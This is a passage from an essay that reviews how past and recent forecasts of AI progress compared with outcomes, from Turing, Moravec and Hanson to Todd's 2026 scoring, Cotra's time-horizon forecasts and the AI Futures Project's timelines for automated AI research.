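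Neither forecast shows that a computer with the power of a brain will think like one. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI". It is valid only if reaching AI takes only more of the same work, and forecasters often leave that step out. Turing's 1950 forecast had the same weakness. He expected that by 2000 a computer with a billion binary digits of memory, about 125 megabytes, would fool a questioner 30% of the time in a typed conversation. Ordinary computers did have about that much memory in 2000, but no one had written a program that could do this. Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass such a test by 2029.

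The economist Robin Hanson extended a different trend. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, described asking researchers in 2012 how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in 20 years. He wanted answers about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that areas that became popular because they succeeded would not bias the results. The usual answer was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant pace, the rest would take:

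20 × 0.90/0.10 = 180 years  (if 10% took 20 years)

20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years  (if 5% took 20 years)

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

| Forecaster | Trend | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Power of a cheap computer | Brain-level hardware in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing per $1,000, with a shrinking doubling time | Brain-level hardware in about 2023 |
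| Hanson, 2012 | Researchers' estimates of the distance covered | Human-level AI between 2192 and 2392 |

These dates are more than 160 years apart, almost entirely because the forecasters chose different trends. Moravec and Kurzweil extended an input that was growing exponentially, while Hanson extended an estimate of ability in a straight line. If the share of the distance covered had instead been doubling every five years, a field at 10% would have needed only 17 more years. Shannon warned in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate along a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially.

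Hanson kept adding answers, and some turned out to be early signs that the rate of progress was changing. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that her field, natural language processing, had come 20% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate it would get there in 2093, but ten years after her answer GPT-4 was writing essays and computer programs. None of the 2012 answers mentioned acceleration. Between 2014 and 2016, four researchers reported it: two in robotics, one in data analysis and one speaking about language. Two others reported a slowdown. Hanson's forecast assumed a constant rate, but the rate in language was already changing.

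### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, whereas the founders overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

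| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
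| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. The researchers' median comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

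Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters did well on some questions. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for the end of 2025 were also mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a security test, for which the median forecast was 62% and models scored 82%.

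Older surveys also had mixed results. Language models improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. That judgment describes the group's average, which can be about right even if the group misses the most important developments.

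Forecasters are also too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he points out that the ranges for one question, about programming contests, overlapped so little that at most half could be right whatever happened. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

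### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Such errors are hard to correct for. In January, for example, Cotra forecast that METR's longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

She relied on Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks, because its estimated horizon of 12 hours was very uncertain. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She reasoned that ten more months of progress would surely take models past 24 hours. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

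METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned and far below the one she made in March to replace it. The comparison is unfair to the March forecast, because METR had moved to harder tasks and Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones. But a forecaster who has just underestimated progress can easily overcorrect, especially when the surprise comes from a single noisy measurement.

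### Recent forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-documented recent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this detailed scenario in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own development during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in the first year.

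The scenario's clearest miss was on the programming test SWE-benchVerified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. In August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of overall progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. By that estimate, the progress forecast in *AI 2027* was too fast, but Todd still judges it one of the most accurate forecasts.

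Other bold claims did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by August it had settled five. Only the prediction of a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came true. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

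This is consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger, while Todd would count it as a small error. The ledger's forecasts were also chosen for being attention-grabbing. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself, has a more balanced record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025.

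### An untested forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts cover three kinds of AI. An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The third and most capable kind outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

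*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. By August, his median was November 2027. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast when more advanced kinds of AI would arrive, though it is too early to score these forecasts. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They see a 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arriving before 2028.

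The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of less than 4%. The group responded by running several simpler projections:

- A straight line through the recent improvement in AI's research skill reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027.
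- Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated point to late 2027.
- Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the projections draw heavily on the same recent data from one company. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the projections are probably too early. The model's failure in August is also a reason for caution about its forecast in November, especially as Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it failed.

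### Forecasting with and without a measured trend

Simon also thought he was extrapolating. According to Dreyfus, Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the power they needed. But they had only a handful of programs and no series of measurements. Simon had told his audience the year before that successful examples were "still very few".

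By Moravec's figures, chess programs had to gain about 1,900 rating points after 1956 to match the world champion. Doing so by 1967, as predicted, would have required more than 170 points a year, but they gained an average of 46. A few years of ratings would have shown that the prediction was far too optimistic.

Recent forecasters had such measurements, and those who trusted the latest trend generally did best. But mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, partly because the same models were improving. A forecaster who correctly guessed that the faster pace would continue would have done well on most of the questions at once, so as evidence of forecasting skill, these eighteen months of results are closer to one test than to a dozen.

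Correct short-term forecasts are weak evidence about when the trend will end. Suppose one forecaster expects the current pace to last until 2040 and another expects it to stop in 2028. Both make the same forecast for 2026, so if it proves correct, that gives no reason to prefer either forecaster.

People who predicted that AI would not take off have no better record. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd now counts Schmidt among the few who got it right. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that thousands of researchers had worked on human-level AI for 62 years and that the field was "not at any sudden inflection point". By then, training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since around 2010. Brooks also told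 journalists not to come back in ten years and ask where the promised general intelligence was. Those ten years end in 2028, just after the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 can be checked.
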